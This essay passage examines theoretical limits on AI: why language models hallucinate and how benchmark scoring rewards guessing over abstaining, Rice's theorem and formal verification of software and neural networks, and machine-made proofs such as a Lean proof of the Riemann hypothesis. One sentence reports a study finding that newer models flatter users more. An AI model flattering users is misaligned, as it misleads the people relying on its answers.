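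A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, because abstaining raises δ. Suppose the training data always give a date. A model that answers correctly for the 80% of questions it has seen and says "I don't know" to the rest makes no mistakes. It is confident in every response, but its responses cover only 80% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls to zero. A model that instead guesses evenly among all 365 dates for unfamiliar people has a δ of zero but is wrong about nearly all of those people.

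Pre-training favours the second model. If δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted statements by a common factor would reduce the next-token loss, so training tends to make that adjustment. Post-training can have other objectives, so Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

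"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination after post-training largely to how developers score their models. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing is never worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If each wrong answer instead lost nine points, a model would benefit from answering only when it was more than 90% sure.

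Hallucination rates in later models vary far more than an inevitable failure would suggest. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. In November, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported 4.2% for a Google model on an updated version of the test, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the updated test uses the same measure, that model gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

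Kalai and Vempala's first example of hallucination was references to articles that don't exist. According to Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Stanford study found that the newest models hardly ever invent references but flatter users more than earlier models did.

Models also make mistakes that neither theorem explains. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Easy questions are neither diagonal constructions nor facts that appear only once, so as far as anyone has proved, the remaining mistakes are an engineering problem.

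### Can anyone verify that a program is safe?

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a user's files. If such a checker existed, it could be applied to a new program that runs some harmless program P and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files exactly if P eventually stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

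People conclude from this that nobody can verify the safety of an AI system. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists undecidability alongside results about whether people can contain or verify AI. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses computational complexity to argue for what it calls a "Can't Check It" barrier.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It allows a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and it allows proofs about particular programs. Programmers can avoid the hard cases by writing a program together with a proof that it is safe, or by rejecting programs without such a proof. They will reject some safe programs, but they can usually write a provably safe one that does the same job.

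Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 fuzzing test programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could establish this. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but a computer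 can check them.

The guarantees cover a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more common. A proof doesn't rule out hardware faults that the model leaves out, and it covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the model and stating what the program should do.

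Verifying a neural network is much harder, though not because of Rice's theorem. A single pass through a network always stops, so in principle one could try every input. But with 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of just 100 tokens. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking simple properties of a standard type of network is NP-complete. They still verified properties of real networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but each had only 300 hidden units, while large language models have billions of weights.

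Those aircraft networks also had precise requirements, such as not advising a turn when the other aircraft is far away. Nobody knows how to write "gives no harmful advice" as a mathematical property of text. A developer could prove that the software running a language model never crashes, but that proof would not restrict what the model outputs.

Verifying what an agent produces is more practical than verifying the agent itself. If a bug-fixing agent must supply a proof with every repair, its users can rely on the proof checker without trusting the agent. This works only for tasks with a formal specification. An agent that also sends emails and negotiates prices does many things that no current proof covers.

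### Can machines do deep mathematics?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a program can generate, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that human minds are not machines, and others have concluded that deep mathematics will always need a person.

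Even when provability is undecidable, a program can eventually find a proof of any provable statement by listing every possible text in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof. If a statement has no proof, this search never ends, and no program can detect every such case.

That search is far too slow to be useful, since there are about 10^1,700 texts of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 50. A mathematician or a trained model has to guess which steps are promising. How well either can guess is an empirical question, and undecidability has no bearing on it. Undecidability also does not apply to a single statement, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer.

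The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was a good test. It concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Cornelißen points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that Alpöge therefore couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is the one in Mathlib.

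Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks used a plain exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and that one independent checker checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

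Cornelißen noted that nobody had yet understood the proof two days after its release. One could reasonably say that deep mathematics includes explaining why a theorem is true, but that is a different claim, and no undecidability theorem supports it either.

### Misreading a limit

Most of these arguments confuse the claim that every method fails on some problem with the claim that every method fails on the problem at hand. Rice, Xu and van Rooij and their colleagues prove versions of the first claim, as do the no-free-lunch theorem and Bylander's theorem on planning. The second claim also requires showing that the problem at hand is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with solving Boolean formulas, which is NP-complete in general, although a fast algorithm solves any formula with at most two terms per clause.

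Some arguments also treat a limit on one part of a system as a limit on the whole. The circuit limits on transformers apply to a single pass, in which the model writes no intermediate steps. Kalai and colleagues report that the language model DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out in its chain of thought. A checker can also compensate for a model's errors. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing a formal proof, because the proof checker rejects the mistakes and the model has to try again.

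A proof that a system can't be perfect doesn't show that it isn't useful. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a model that gives one wrong answer in a trillion counts as hallucinating, just as one that is always wrong does. How much a mistake matters depends on the task. A wrong date in a first draft takes a minute to correct, but a wrong step invalidates a proof, and there a proof checker can catch the model's errors.

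### Limits that survive

No future AI will correctly judge whether each program is safe, or whether each statement has a proof. Even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are too long for any machine to write down. No computable formula can give an upper limit on the length of each provable statement's shortest proof, because a machine could then decide whether any statement is provable by checking every text up to that length.

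Limits on computing time also hold. An agent asked to list all strings of 100 bits would have to print about 10^30 of them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a message to be decrypted. If the cipher is as secure as cryptographers believe, no practical system can decrypt the message without the key, however intelligent it is, though it can answer "I don't know".

Language models may also face an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and variety. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies models that learn a language from valid examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise this research as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or miss part of the range of valid ones. A model can avoid invalid statements by saying "I don't know", but it then misses more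 of the valid ones.

The limit on arbitrary facts is the hardest to overcome by building a better model. Post-training can teach a model to say that it has never seen someone's birthday, and an agent can look it up in a register or ask someone. But if no source the agent can reach contains the date, its best guess will be right about one time in 365.
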